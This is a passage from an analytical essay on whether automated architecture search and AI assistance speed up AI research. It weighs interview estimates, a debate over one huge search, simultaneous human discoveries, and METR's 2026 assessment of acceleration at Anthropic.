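They do not establish it, however. One reader of Davidson's post used the same symmetry to object that someone with an abacus and today's researchers could have concluded from the formula that modern chips would speed up AI progress only a few-fold, which is absurd. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, and a formula with such a low ceiling cannot easily explain how useful that growth was.

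Researchers inside AI companies gave a similar mix of answers. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading companies, held in March 2024, before the agent-run searches existed. The interviewees were asked to imagine 30 AI copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would multiply labor by 900 while compute grew only at its usual rate. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. They guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how uncertain they were.

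A hypothetical example shows why 900 times the labor might bring so little. If an experiment takes one day to plan and code and two days to run, thinking 30 times as fast cuts the planning and coding to 48 minutes but makes the whole cycle only about 1.5 times as fast. To do better, the researchers would have to find shorter experiments, stop bad ones early or choose better ones.

The interviewees disagreed about how much better the choice of experiments could get. One thought that people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much anyone can improve. Another thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, in which a few are worth far more than the rest. This is a serious objection to the bell-curve calculation above. If the chance of exceeding a value *v* falls as 1/*v*², a hundred times as many draws makes the typical best draw ten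 times as valuable. The accuracies of cells in one search space look nothing like a power law, but the value of research ideas in general might follow one.

They also warned that many small experiments can't always replace a large one, because some techniques work only at large scale. For instance, training on human feedback may do little for a model the size of GPT-2, although it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Architecture searches that rank small, briefly trained candidates have the same weakness. Forethought lists architectural changes among what researchers would still need compute to test, but does not discuss automated search for them.

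### One enormous search

Architecture search appears by name in an older debate about whether AI could improve very suddenly. In one scenario, a company spends $1 billion on a single architecture search and finds a design that, once trained, can do most intellectual work as well as people can, although no earlier system came close. Those who take this scenario seriously point out that nobody would have run such a large search before. A search that moves step by step might also get lucky and reach a far better region of the design space than other runs did.

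Critics answer that somebody would probably have run a $100 million search before a larger one. If a search picks architectures at random, ten times the budget gives at most ten times the chance of success. And if one architecture in 10¹⁰ is good enough while one in 10⁹ is nearly good enough, the smaller search is as likely to find a nearly good enough architecture as the larger one is to find a good enough one. Almost-human systems would then appear first. Critics also note that extra trials soon add little when quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, since the expected best is 0.990 with 100 draws and 0.999 with 1,000.

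The reply is that real searches are not random. An evolutionary search depends on which designs it can reach through a series of small changes, and a design that is almost good enough may not lead to a better one. This is a fair criticism of the mathematics, which also assumes an even spread of quality only for convenience.

Published searches support the critics, though not decisively. Accuracy improved gradually, and searches that used thousands of GPU-days ended within a few tenths of a point of one another. But people had built most of the search spaces to be full of good designs, so these searches would show no jump in accuracy even if jumps were possible elsewhere. Even in the AutoML-Zero space, where good programs were extremely rare, the best evolved program combined techniques that researchers already knew.

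The critics' best question is how the company would know which search to run. Someone who chooses a search space that contains the decisive design, and a score that ranks it highly, has already done much of the research.

### Human research was parallel too

People also searched in parallel, so it is misleading to read the history as a few sequential insights beating thousands of parallel trials. Hundreds of groups tried to improve image networks between 2012 and 2017, and the line from AlexNet to DenseNet includes only the ideas that worked. The transformer's designers discarded an unknown number of variants, and most later changes to it failed in independent tests. Selecting only the successes afterwards makes the process look more like a chain of insights than it was.

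Simultaneous discoveries support this view. The VGG and Inception papers appeared in the same month. Two groups independently found that a well-tuned LSTM beats newer cells, and two found that local search is a strong baseline. People proposed the swish function in the same year that an automatic search found it. Several of these steps were evidently possible for more than one group once the earlier work existed. The overlap is also an example of the duplicated effort Trammell describes.

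Some insights still depended on earlier ones, as when ResNet led to stochastic depth and then to DenseNet. More groups in 2014 might have found ResNet sooner, but they could not have worked on all three at once.

The early searches missed attention because their search spaces excluded it, and a sequential search of those spaces would have missed it too. It is therefore no safer to draw the opposite conclusion, that search failed because it was parallel. Architecture search as a field was also sequential, because people kept changing the spaces and methods in response to problems in earlier searches. Much of the apparent progress in search therefore came from the kind of sequence of human insights that search was supposed to replace.

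Nobody has run the experiment that would settle whether parallel trials can replace a sequence of insights. It would give a group of researchers and an automatic search the same starting knowledge and total compute, and count every discarded trial on both sides. The closest studies compare automatic searches with random search or tuned baselines. These comparisons test the search method but do not measure what a research community would have done with 22,400 GPU-days.

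### The acceleration at Anthropic

By 2026, AI companies were running a much larger and less controlled version of this experiment on their own research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), draws on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

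The main finding is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the pace on messier work is less certain.

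The headline figure measures how quickly the finished models improve, so it can't show whether the improvement came from more trials or better ideas. A company could double that pace by testing twice as many ideas, choosing better ones, or fixing bugs sooner. The evidence that might have distinguished these causes is not public. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, and Mowshowitz notes that it redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

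Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the redacted parts, estimates how much faster the researchers must be working. Algorithms are only one source of better models, so doubling the rate of overall progress without faster growth in training compute requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Labor is also only one input to better algorithms. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally and that ρ = 0 in the formula above, so the labor needed grows with the square of the speedup, to 4 to 9 times as much. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she estimates roughly 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

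Cotra likens a tenfold speedup of this kind to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. She stresses that this differs from having ten times as many researchers, and she doubts that any amount of hiring could have achieved as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the term "serial labor acceleration" for employees who work several times faster. On Cotra's account, AI has helped mainly by shortening the human part of each research step, so more steps can follow one another in a year. Her estimate depends on the assumed formula rather than on observation of the steps.

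Experiment compute may explain more of the acceleration than METR allowed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling the pace of progress takes 3.5 times as much labor if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute for experiments also doubles. After accounting for growth in compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that a large part of it came from the capacity to run more and larger trials.
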